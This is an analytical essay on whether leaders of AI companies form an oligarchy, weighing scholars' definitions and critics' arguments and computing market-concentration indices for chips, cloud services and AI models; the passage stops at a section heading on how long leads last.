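# Are the leaders of AI companies becoming an oligarchy? The argument, the replies and the evidence

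## What the oligarchy argument claims, and what would count for or against it

Since the early 2020s, a growing number of scholars, politicians and religious leaders have argued that a few artificial intelligence (AI) companies and their executives hold too much power. Many of these critics call the executives oligarchs. They point out that very few firms can pay for the most capable AI systems, that several of the executives are among the richest people alive, and that some fund candidates or have worked for a president. The executives also publish essays and manifestos on how society and world politics should work, which critics read as a political programme. In its strongest form, the argument is that these leaders are building a society in which being ahead in innovation justifies eliminating rivals and people who no longer produce.

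The AI supply chain spans several industries. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, designs most of the chips AI runs on, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with those chips and rent out compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Developers use the compute to train frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known Western developers are OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them, often by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last layer is applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants. Some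 companies work at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

### Oligarchy and oligopoly

An oligarchy is rule by a few people, whereas an oligopoly is a market with few sellers. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, but that doesn't make their chief executives the rulers of the United States or France. In the *Politics*, Aristotle called rule by a few an aristocracy if they ruled for the common good and an oligarchy if they ruled for their own. He argued that the number of rulers was almost incidental, because oligarchs rule on account of their wealth and are few only because the rich are few everywhere.

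Modern scholars still stress wealth but no longer require that the wealthy hold office. Julie Cohen's *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the fullest statement of the case against the technology executives, takes its definition from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters. He defines oligarchs as people who command enormous material resources and can use them to defend or increase their personal wealth and social position, which he calls "wealth defense". Every society has elites, but only a society with extreme private fortunes can have oligarchs. Oligarchs also differ from capitalists, whose spending in the market affects politics, because they spend money directly in politics and affect the economy that way. The effects must also be systemic, meaning that other people cannot avoid them. Cohen prefers this definition to the older "iron law" of the sociologist Robert Michels, who held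 that every large organisation ends up under a small ruling circle. His view would make every trade union an oligarchy, which is too broad to single out any particular group.

Winters describes four types of oligarchy. Warlords use force themselves and act separately. Members of a ruling oligarchy also hold the means of force, but they govern together through institutions. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one man holds the means of force and protects the fortunes of the rest, as Suharto did in Indonesia. Civil oligarchs have given up force altogether. The law protects their property, and they put their effort mainly into avoiding tax. Winters thinks a group can fall between these types and can move from one towards another. Civil oligarchs need no dictator, so they can exist inside a working democracy.

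The remedies differ too. Antitrust law can break up or restrain some oligopolies. At a 2025 discussion that Harvard Kennedy School wrote up, Cohen pointed out that antitrust "is not personal": a case is brought against an identifiable company and does not reach the private fortunes behind it or the legal structure that lets founders keep control.

The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2022) wrote in *The battle between autocracy and democracy has blinded us to the A.I. oligopoly* that today's technology oligopolists "fall short of being oligarchs", for two reasons. First, Aristotle's term implied rule by bad people, whereas the AI oligopolists had set out to do good. Second, like the oil and steel magnates before them, they had influence but could not rule directly, and had no collective interest in doing so beyond a general wish to keep their privileged position. He described their politics as varied,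 with Jeff Bezos of Amazon a liberal, the investor Peter Thiel a conservative and Musk a libertarian.

The point about character is weak because neither Aristotle nor Winters defines oligarchs by their character. Aristotle asked whose interest the rulers serve, and people can serve their own interest without being villains. Winters asks only what the rich do with their wealth. Ignacio Cofone gives the same reply in his January 2026 Jotwell review of Cohen's article. He argues that the technology elite are oligarchs because they can use their wealth to build infrastructure, and through it make private rules beyond democratic accountability. Being rich would not be enough. Wallach makes an exception for the wish to keep a privileged position, which is very nearly what Winters means by wealth defence. Later in the same piece, Wallach calls these people "tech oligarchs" without qualification.

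His other point is better. Winters sets a low bar, because a civil oligarch need never govern anybody. Showing that Musk or Zuckerberg meets this definition therefore shows much less than most readers would take "oligarch" to mean, since the word tends to evoke post-Soviet Russia. The more interesting question is whether AI leaders are moving from civil oligarchy to a form in which they rule. Cohen thinks this has begun in the United States. Wallach wrote before Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the body that shut agencies and laid off federal workers in 2025. That episode counts against the claim that technology leaders have no interest in ruling, although it involved only one man, whose tenure was brief.

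### Power in a few hands

Cohen argues that technology oligarchs differ from ordinary capitalists because their control is personal. Founders normally give up some control when their company sells shares to the public. Many technology founders kept theirs, often through dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes and let a founder control a company while owning a minority of it. In such firms, Cohen writes, "corporate choices are personal choices". The firms also became infrastructure that other businesses and governments depend on for communication and computing. Besides defending their wealth, she adds, the owners practise "wealth offense", her term for ways of multiplying money that are open only to the very rich, including large parts of venture capital.

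Technology oligarchs fit none of Winters's four types. She told the audience at Harvard Kennedy School that they pay taxes, testify in Congress and keep no private armies, yet rule "like petty despots" on their own platforms.

Cohen presents her account as speculative, and she built it for technology platforms in general. It fits the AI industry unevenly. Her list of leading companies includes Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, SpaceX and Palantir, but neither Nvidia nor Anthropic. She treats OpenAI as an exception because an independent board controls it. Her argument relies on executives having personal command of their companies, and whether AI executives have it needs to be checked firm by firm.

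In the introduction to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of essays on technology and global order, Maha Rafi Atal portrays the executives as would-be sovereigns who claim authority to govern others without outside interference. Much of her evidence concerns land. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting a technology company with at least 78 square miles of land and $1 billion to invest levy its own taxes and run its own courts and school districts. SpaceX set out to turn the area around its Texas launch site into a company town called Starbase. Praxis, a venture backed by Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen, tried to buy Greenland. Atal argues that although these men talk of escaping the state, they depend on capture, in which a public body serves the private interests it is meant to govern.

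This is strong evidence of ambition but mixed evidence of power. Starbase did become a city in 2025, but the governor of Nevada backed down after a public outcry, and Greenland was not for sale. Two of Atal's co-authors, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, argue in their own essay that the American government presses technology firms into its rivalry with China, and that it has reprimanded Apple for moving part of its supply chain to India and Vietnam instead of the United States. Atal and colleagues leave open whether the firms are using the government or the government is using the firms.

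Pope Leo XIV gives a similar account of concentrated power in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) issued in May 2026, without accusing any particular executive. He writes that in many cases major companies, not states, control platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power, and that when few people hold such power it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. He describes an "epistemic, economic and political asymmetry" in which a few people know, own and decide more than everyone else. He is also concerned about the values inside AI systems, and writes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by ...". He asks people to stop assuming that technical power automatically gives a right to govern.

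In a 2026 commentary on the encyclical, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse reads its central point as a criticism of a system in which efficiency, control and profit become the standard for every decision, whoever is in charge. If Risse is right, replacing today's executives with better-intentioned ones would change little. He also finds that the encyclical gives too little detail about institutions. It calls for robust law and independent oversight but does not specify which bodies should have which powers.

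### The talented and the untalented

The critics make bolder claims about what the leaders want, and have thinner evidence for them. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, gave the most pointed description in a speech in Paris in early 2025, which the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing* summarises. She argued that DOGE, which had just started work, was putting an extreme ideology into practice. As she describes it, this ideology, called neoreaction or extreme corporate libertarianism, holds that people are either talented or untalented, as measured by technological innovation and corporate success. The talented form a natural aristocracy who deserve unlimited wealth and power, owe nothing to equality or the common good, and should replace nation states with corporate ones. Harvard Kennedy School reports that Allen repeated the description in an article for *The Atlantic*.

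Allen also described a second outlook among the technology elite, which she called effective altruism or synthetic technocracy. Its adherents would also let a few companies accumulate wealth and technical control, but they would protect the people whom automation leaves worse off, for instance with a universal basic income, and those people would keep a voice through the state. Allen dislikes this outlook too, because she thinks a good life requires more than an income and expects a divided society dependent on welfare. But supporting people who no longer produce is very different from eliminating them, so it matters a great deal to the argument which outlook, if either, a given executive holds.

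Writers disagree about how much influence neoreaction has. *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* (Barba-Kay 2025) lists the movement's usual claims: democracy is inefficient, equality is a myth that serves the ruling caste, and some kind of monarch or chief executive would govern better. Its best-known writer, the blogger Curtis Yarvin, has sympathetic readers in Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance. Yet Barba-Kay calls the evidence that anyone in the Trump administration has tried to carry out Yarvin's programme "scant and exaggerated". Barba-Kay has no obvious reason to play the influence down, since he is a friend of Allen's and thinks Yarvin's ideas do not survive scrutiny. The political scientist Henry Farrell, speaking alongside Cohen at Harvard Kennedy School, took a view closer to Allen's and said that the ideology reveals the values behind DOGE. Settling this would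 take evidence of why particular officials did particular things, not just evidence that they had read Yarvin.

Cohen makes a broader charge. She interprets the race for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across the board, as a bid to remove humans, including legislators and judges, and their inconvenient moral commitments from the places where societies make decisions. She concedes that the executives' visions differ, but says democracy is an obstacle in all of them. Some of her evidence supports this only weakly. For example, she cites Altman's remark that society and technology should evolve together, step by step, with tight feedback and safety requirements, which is hard to read as hostile to democracy. Her forecast is also milder than the strongest form of the argument, because the privileged few who enjoy ease and convenience still need ordinary people to do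 the low-level work that keeps the data flowing.

Leo XIV comes closest to the language of uselessness, in a passage on transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human condition. He thinks such ideas form the background in "some centers of technological power". Once people regard humans as something to perfect or surpass, he warns, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy, and may start to justify sacrifices that fall on the most vulnerable. He is warning about where this way of thinking leads and does not say that anyone has planned it.

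So none of these critics quite makes the strongest form of the argument. To reach it, a reader has to combine what Allen says about the untalented, Cohen about the left-behind and Leo XIV about less useful lives, then add a purpose that none of the three asserts in full. The combined claim could still be true, but these critics can't be cited as authorities for it.

### The argument in eight premises

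Set out in order, the argument has eight premises, which fall under three claims.

The market claim is that a few firms control AI and will go on controlling it.

1. A few firms hold the layers of the AI supply chain on which everyone else depends.
2. Those firms keep their lead, because newcomers cannot match their spending and because they buy up or shut out rivals.

The political claim is that the leaders of these firms have power over public decisions that elections and courts do not check.

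3. A few individuals, and not boards or ordinary shareholders, decide what the firms do.
4. Those individuals know things about frontier models, and take decisions about them, that outsiders cannot see.
5. They turn wealth, access and control of infrastructure into influence over public decisions.
6. Voters, courts and governments cannot stop them.

The intent claim is that these leaders want a society in which being ahead in innovation justifies eliminating rivals and the unproductive.

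7. The leaders believe that success in innovation gives a person a right to rule, and that people who no longer produce have a weaker claim on society.
8. They act on this belief, and accept the elimination of rivals and of the unproductive as a consequence.

"Eliminate" can mean several things here. Companies regularly eliminate rivals by outselling or buying them, mostly legally. Eliminating people might mean taking their jobs, leaving them without income or a political voice, or letting them die. Evidence for the milder meanings is easy to find, but it is not evidence for the worse ones, so anyone who uses the word should say which meaning they intend and keep to it.

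The argument also needs all eight premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all eight were true would be 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 per cent. The premises are not independent, since a person who fully controls a company will find it easier to sway officials. That makes the combined probability higher, but it cannot exceed the probability of the least likely premise.

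### Why the claims come apart

Each claim can be true while the next is false. China has had giant technology firms whose founders could not defy the state. Wallach recounts how the Chinese government became alarmed by fortunes large enough to compete with its own influence, and regulated the technology giants so heavily that their market value fell dramatically. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had been the most powerful capitalist in the country but almost disappeared from public view. The market claim could likewise be true of American AI while the government remained firmly in charge.

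People can also gain political power without dominating a market. Cohen counts Andreessen among the oligarchs because of his influence in venture capital, although he runs no dominant platform. A highly competitive AI industry might still make a few people rich enough to sway public policy, so proof that the market is open would not refute the political claim.

Unchecked power does not imply a sinister purpose. The leaders might only want growth, or they might sincerely pursue the public good as they see it, with a basic income for everyone else. Anyone who objects to unaccountable power has grounds to object whatever the leaders' motives. Conversely, a person can hold ugly views about unproductive people without having the power to act on them.

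### What evidence would settle each claim

The first evidence to check for the market claim is market share at each layer of the supply chain. Economists summarise shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when there is one seller. High scores support the claim, much more so if the same firms lead year after year. The claim weakens if the market is what economists call contestable, meaning that newcomers catch up, customers can switch suppliers easily, or open-weight models stay close to the frontier. Shares can understate or overstate a firm's power. A start-up that takes customers from Google's models may be renting Google's compute to do it, and a firm with most of a market today may lose it when a rival releases a better product.

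The strongest evidence for the political claim would be a case in which a public decision went an executive's way against the wishes of voters or legislators, and neither a court nor the next elected government could undo it. Governments that overrule AI firms and make their decisions last are evidence against the claim, and so are executives who spend their influence fighting one another. Donations and dinners are weaker evidence because they show only access. An official who does what an executive asked may have wanted to do it anyway, and Taggart and Schindler's essay points out that a company working closely with the state may be doing so under compulsion rather than controlling it.

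Motives are hardest to establish. Good evidence for the intent claim would be an executive's own repeated statements, read in context, that less productive people deserve less. Private documents would be stronger evidence than public ones, and acting on the idea at a financial loss would be stronger still. Costly acts in the other direction, such as paying for income support or backing laws that bind the executive's own company, would undermine the claim. Outcomes prove little about motive. If AI puts millions of people out of work, that is a harm and perhaps a sign of indifference, but competition could produce the same result even if the executives wished everyone well. The intent claim also cannot be tested if critics treat every harsh statement as candour and every kind one as public relations, or if defenders do the opposite.

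## How concentrated the AI industry is, layer by layer

The market claim is the easiest of the three to check with numbers, because economists have long had standard measures of how few sellers a market has. The three-firm share is the combined market share of the three largest sellers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, which gives large sellers far more weight than small ones. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one firm grows to 70 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the score rises to 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four for 2,500 and about two for 5,200.

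The three-firm share is simpler than the index but doesn't show how unequal the three firms are. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The index would have been at least 1,323 (3 × 21²) if they had split that evenly, and at least 3,723 if one had held 61 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Their actual shares were 29, 20 and 13 per cent (which add up to 62 because of rounding), so the three contributed 29² + 20² + 13², or 1,410, to the index.

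Competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine more closely. Under their 2023 guidelines, American regulators presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than a set amount (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Their 2010 guidelines had set the threshold at 2,500. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, which is between the two thresholds. The 2023 guidelines still shape enforcement, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

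The European Commission's thresholds are similar. Under its 2004 guidelines, the Commission is unlikely to object to a merger between competitors if the index stays below 1,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000, it accepts a merger that adds up to 250 points, and above that, one that adds up to 150. A draft revision of April 2026 kept most of these numbers and extended them to mergers between companies that don't compete, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* (2026). The Commission adopted new guidelines in December for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

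These thresholds all apply to proposed mergers. A company that reaches 80 per cent of a market by making a better product breaks no merger rule, and a market that scores 1,801 can still be competitive. The thresholds are useful here mainly as a common yardstick.

### Machines, chips and minerals

The widest set of figures comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, calculates HHIs for the layers of the AI supply chain. He finds that concentration is lowest among AI models and cloud companies and far higher among the suppliers of chips and raw materials. He squares only the shares of firms or countries that a source lists separately and treats all others as tiny, so the true index would be higher if the others included a large rival. He also grades each figure by how directly it was observed, from official counts at the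 top to rough stand-ins at the bottom.

ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet printing machines, so that step scores 10,000 on the index. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working unit, so that step scores 8,100. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. That step scores 4,174. The largest of the three has about 57 per cent of the market, so the other two must have about 22 and 21 per cent.

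For AI accelerators, the processors used for training, Akimitsu gives only the leading share. One company, which can only be Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent. The square of 86 is 7,396, and the other 14 per cent adds between almost nothing, if many small rivals share it, and 196, if a single rival has it all. The index therefore lies between 7,396 and 7,592. The 86 per cent is an analysts' estimate, and such estimates depend on whether the analysts count chips that Google designs and runs in its own data centres.

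Some steps in chip-making are less of a bottleneck than Akimitsu suggests. He calls chip-factory equipment a near-chokepoint because five firms hold 70 per cent of the market. But five firms with 14 per cent each would add only 980 to the index, little more than half the American threshold. Five firms also make 90 per cent of silicon wafers, but that market could score as low as 1,620, which is still below the threshold. Chip-design software, where three firms have 74 per cent, is above it at 2,030.

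For raw materials, the figures compare countries, not companies. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and the index is 9,804. It also processes 90 per cent of rare earths and 93 per cent of graphite. Geology explains little of this, since China has only about a third of the world's graphite reserves. China built refineries while other countries closed theirs. Other countries could build their own, but it would take years. China has already used its position by requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banning gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

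Akimitsu also shows how controlling an input gives power over those who need it. When an input's price rises by some percentage, the cost of the finished product rises by that percentage times the input's share of total cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1 per cent, so a country that controls gallium has power only because it can refuse to sell. Servers, by contrast, account for about 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Akimitsu cites. A 10 per cent rise in server prices would therefore raise the total by about 6 per cent. As a dominant maker of accelerators, Nvidia can hurt its customers by raising prices as well as by withholding supply.

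So a few suppliers do control layers that everyone else depends on, as the argument's first premise requires. But apart from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the people who control those suppliers are mostly not the ones critics call oligarchs. The Chinese state controls the gallium, and even Nvidia is missing from Cohen's list of leading companies. ASML's monopoly is not evidence against Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg, because it constrains them as much as anyone else.

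### Cloud companies and the ownership of compute

Three companies hold most of the cloud market. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy's latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, when the world spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. The squares of those shares add up to 1,293 (676 + 361 + 256). Alibaba and Oracle had 4 per cent each, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had 3. Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 each, and another dozen companies had about 1 each. The squares of these smaller shares add only 65. The total is about 1,360, the same as in a market split equally among a little more than seven firms.

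That is well under the American threshold, but one large merger could push the market over it. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. A merger of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would add 2 × 19 × 16, or 608 points, and bring the index to nearly 2,000.

Cloud revenue is also the closest public proxy for who owns compute, though a rough one. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* (2025) defines the market as rented servers, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. Much of this revenue has nothing to do with AI. For example, what a hospital pays to keep its records on Amazon's servers counts towards Amazon's share. The measure also leaves out any data centre that a developer fills with accelerators solely for its own use.

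The cloud figure could overstate or understate how concentrated AI compute is. CoreWeave rents out mainly AI processors, so its share of AI compute is probably larger than its 2 per cent of the cloud, which would make AI compute less concentrated. But companies such as Google and Microsoft also use a great deal of compute for their own products, which would make it more concentrated. For this reason, Akimitsu classes the cloud index as a proxy. It is a fairly good measure of who can rent computing power to others, but it can't be used to establish who owns the machines that train frontier models.

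### Models: releases, use, downloads and revenue

At the model layer, measured concentration depends heavily on what one counts. Counting releases gives the lowest index. Akimitsu uses Epoch AI's database, which lists 164 frontier models for 2025, and reports an index of about 490 by developer. An industry of about 20 equal firms would have the same index (10,000 divided by 490 is 20.4).

This is good evidence that many organisations can build a capable model, but poor evidence about who has customers, because every release counts once. A developer that publishes ten variants of a model nobody uses gets ten times the weight of a developer with one widely used model. The count also relies on a broad definition of the frontier, since it includes 164 models from a single year.

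Measuring concentration by usage should fix this problem. Akimitsu takes his usage figures from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest of about a dozen providers had 19 per cent of the activity, and no other had as much as 16 per cent. The concentration index was 1,149, equivalent to a market of nearly nine equal-sized firms.

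OpenRouter captures only a small and unusual part of AI use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered it as a source of usage data for open models but decided against it. They explain in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that its selection of models and its user base are limited, and that its figures lean towards models that programmers cannot easily reach elsewhere. Its data also leave out a bank that buys access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or someone who opens a chatbot on a phone. If direct customers mostly choose the two or three best-known companies, the true index for use is higher than 1,149, perhaps much higher. Akimitsu's rule of leaving out small unlisted firms does not correct for these missing customers.

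Longpre and colleagues instead measured weekly downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work there, so they had access to the site's own records. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models, which account for 97.6 per cent of all downloads on the site.

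Automated software keeps downloading old models long after people have stopped using them. One popular program, for example, downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its routine tests. The researchers therefore counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. For their history of market shares, they credited downloads of modified models to the developer of the original.

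The study found that the concentration of downloads fell sharply and then rose slightly. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI took 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and in 2021 the index was around 3,000 or higher for both developers and countries. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions of it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half. Companies of all kinds had 69 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 37 per cent in 2025. Concentration rose again in 2025, this time around Chinese firms. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

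Even after that rise, the market for open models is fragmented. The developer with the most downloads in the latest year, at 16.4 per cent, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models to run more efficiently. The squared shares of the top ten developers add up to 463. The other developers, none of which has more than 2.2 per cent, can add at most about 103. The index is therefore between 463 and 566, equivalent to about 18 to 22 developers of equal size, which is close to the figure for releases. If lmstudio-community's downloads were credited to the models' original developers instead, the index would stay below 900 even if all of them went to DeepSeek.

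Longpre and colleagues recommend their figures for broad trends, not for precise estimates of concentration. A single download may serve a million people or none. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whom Longpre and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that closed models, which customers can reach only through the company that owns them, had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. The growth of hobbyist developers on Hugging Face was therefore among open models, which bring in about a twentieth of the revenue.

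Revenue would probably give the highest concentration score of any measure at the model layer. Nagle and Yue's 95 per cent figure alone doesn't show how many companies share it. If five companies split it evenly, with 19 per cent each, the index would be about 1,805, right at the American threshold. Any inequality among the five would push it higher. The five-way split is only an illustration, but few closed developers have large sales, and those sales are unlikely to be equal.

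Neither Akimitsu nor Longpre and colleagues measure consumer use. This is a serious gap in the evidence on the market claim, because most people know AI as a chatbot or as a feature of a phone or search engine. A company can reach those people through products they already use, and counts of releases or downloads would not show that advantage.

### Firms or countries

Measuring concentration by country instead of by firm changes the result even more. Of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's list for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 (48 per cent) and American organisations 68 (41 per cent). Squaring those two shares and adding them gives an index of 3,985 before other countries are counted, compared with about 490 when the same list is measured by developer. The difference comes entirely from the grouping, since the country index combines rivals such as DeepSeek and Alibaba into a single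 Chinese share.

OpenRouter activity is also more concentrated by country than by provider. The index is 1,149 by provider and at least 5,445 by country, with Chinese models accounting for about 66 per cent of activity and American models for 33 per cent.

Akimitsu reports that the national index for releases rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, and he concludes that the model layer is "becoming more so", meaning more concentrated by country. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released up to July. He marks it as provisional, but it is weaker than that suggests because a single model can change it substantially. If each model belongs to one country, the only way to divide 23 models that gives 5,539 is 16 for one country, 6 for a second and 1 for a third. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index by 341 points, to 5,198. In the 2025 list,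 moving one model from China to the United States would change the index by only about 7 points.

Using the exact counts, the national index for 2025 is between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the remaining 17 models divide among other countries. The index therefore seems to have risen by roughly 1,100 points from 2023 to 2025, less than half the 2,562-point increase that the partial year would suggest.

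Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers had 15.8 per cent. Together, these shares add only about 540 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration. More than half of the downloads were of models made by individuals or online groups to which Longpre and colleagues assign no country. The idea that China and the United States divide AI between them fits the release of frontier models much better than it fits downloads of open ones.

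A national index can be high even when dozens of companies in each country compete fiercely, so the national figures would be relevant to the market claim only if the companies within each country acted together. The figures do matter to a government that fears depending on foreign models.

### The same few firms?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, sees the industry differently from Akimitsu. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that AI was never really open to newcomers. At the start of 2023, challengers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI seemed about to disrupt the market. Two years later, the institute writes, the important players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two depended on the incumbents' money. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and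 Google backed Anthropic.

On this view, counting developers misses how the companies depend on one another. Large technology firms already had the data, computing infrastructure and cash. They also benefit from the belief that bigger models are better, because they control the resources needed to build them. Marciniak (2026) makes the same case more generally in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. He argues that even when several models are available, they may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. Access to compute leads to better models, which bring in customers, whose payments buy more compute. He recommends studying the whole network of dependencies, not just the market for models.

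If the six companies on AI Now's list had equal shares, the index would be 1,667, under the American mark. If OpenAI were counted as part of Microsoft and Anthropic as part of Google because of their financial ties, those two groups would each have a third of the market, the other two companies would each have a sixth, and the index would rise to 2,778.

However, an investor with a minority stake may have little say in what a developer does, and the developer may be trying hard to take customers from the investor's own models. The true figure is presumably between 1,667 and 2,778, and closer to 1,667 if the developers make their own decisions. Reed Smith notes that the Commission's draft guidelines include its first guidance on minority stakes in competitors, which can still weaken competition through shared profits, influence or the flow of information.

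A bigger weakness of AI Now's list is that it includes no Chinese companies, although Chinese organisations released nearly half of the frontier models of 2025. It also names companies without giving their market shares, so readers cannot tell whether two firms dominate a market or six divide it evenly.

The institute's figures on private funding are also evidence both for and against concentration. In early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, while OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. Sums like these keep most newcomers out, but they also make the leading developers dependent on investors' continuing goodwill, which would be odd if they controlled their market. AI Now partly accepts this, calling the power of the technology oligarchy "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". Its claim that no profitable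 uses for AI were even on the horizon now looks too strong, because Anthropic has since entered Synergy's top ten with about 2 per cent of $168 billion in quarterly revenue, although this doesn't show that it makes a profit.

In reply to this criticism, Akimitsu argues that regulators and scholars have focused on models, the most competitive layer when measured by firm, while the real bottlenecks are in chips and minerals. He also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a firm with a high market share can't raise its prices if entry is easy or the buyer is powerful. The firm may also have won its share by being more efficient.

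Much of this reply stands. There are at least a dozen serious providers of models, and a customer who dislikes one can switch to another, which is not true of ASML's machines. But part of the contrast comes from how Akimitsu defines each market. He divides chips into single steps, such as one type of printing machine, but treats the cloud as one whole market, including the hospital's records. This broad definition lowers the cloud layer's score and widens the gap between it and chips, which makes his pattern look stronger, not weaker as he writes. A narrower market, such as the rental of large clusters of AI processors, might score well above 1,360.

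The reply's evidence about models is also weaker than it seems. One figure counts releases without counting customers, and the other comes from a routing service that many customers never use. Both could be true in a market where a handful of closed developers earn nearly all the money.

### The measure that fits the market claim

| What is counted | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent | Source |
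|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
| AI accelerators | 86% (Nvidia) | 7,396 to 7,592 | 1.3 | Calculated from Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 26% (Amazon) | about 1,360 | 7.4 | Calculated from Haranas |
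| Model use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Open-model downloads, year to August 2025 | 16.4% | 463 to 566 | 18 to 22 | Calculated from Longpre and colleagues |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | – | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | 48% (China) | at least 3,985 | at most 2.5 countries | Calculated from Akimitsu |

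AI can look competitive or close to a monopoly depending on which figure is quoted, 490 or 7,400. Both figures are sound, but the market claim is about control, and some of these measures have little to do with control. A company controls AI if others need something it has and cannot readily get it elsewhere. Publishing a model doesn't give a company that control. Nor does having many people download a model for free, because they can keep using their copies whatever the company does next.

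The best measure of concentration would be each company's share of the compute that trains and runs AI, credited to whoever decides how it is used. Revenue from models should be reported alongside it. Compute is the better test because rivals can't do without it and need years to build it. Revenue would show which developers customers rely on and correct for release counts, which give too much weight to models nobody pays for. Both measures should compare firms, because the claim is about firms. A good analyst would calculate each measure twice, once with OpenAI and Anthropic as independent and once with each added to its main backers, and report the range.

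Cloud revenue comes closest to this among the figures in the table. The cloud market is an ordinary oligopoly, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61 per cent and none has much more than a quarter. Each can lose customers to the other two. A customer who switches will most likely still be paying for Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia's hold on accelerators is much tighter than any cloud company's hold on its market. How worrying either position is depends a great deal on how long it lasts.

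## Whether leads last and how leading firms treat rivals

*Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), describes how quickly a market share can go out of date. They circulated a first draft in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, whose AI products ran on GPT-4, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra had to rewrite the paper because 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4.

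Their evidence came from LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. If one model scores Δ points more than another, the chance that people prefer its answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). At the time, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so the chance that people would prefer its answer was about 55 per cent. Against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, the chance was only 58 per cent.

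The argument's second premise is that the leading firms keep their lead. Market shares at one point in time can't establish this, because it depends on how easily rivals can enter the market and compete.

### How long anyone stays on top

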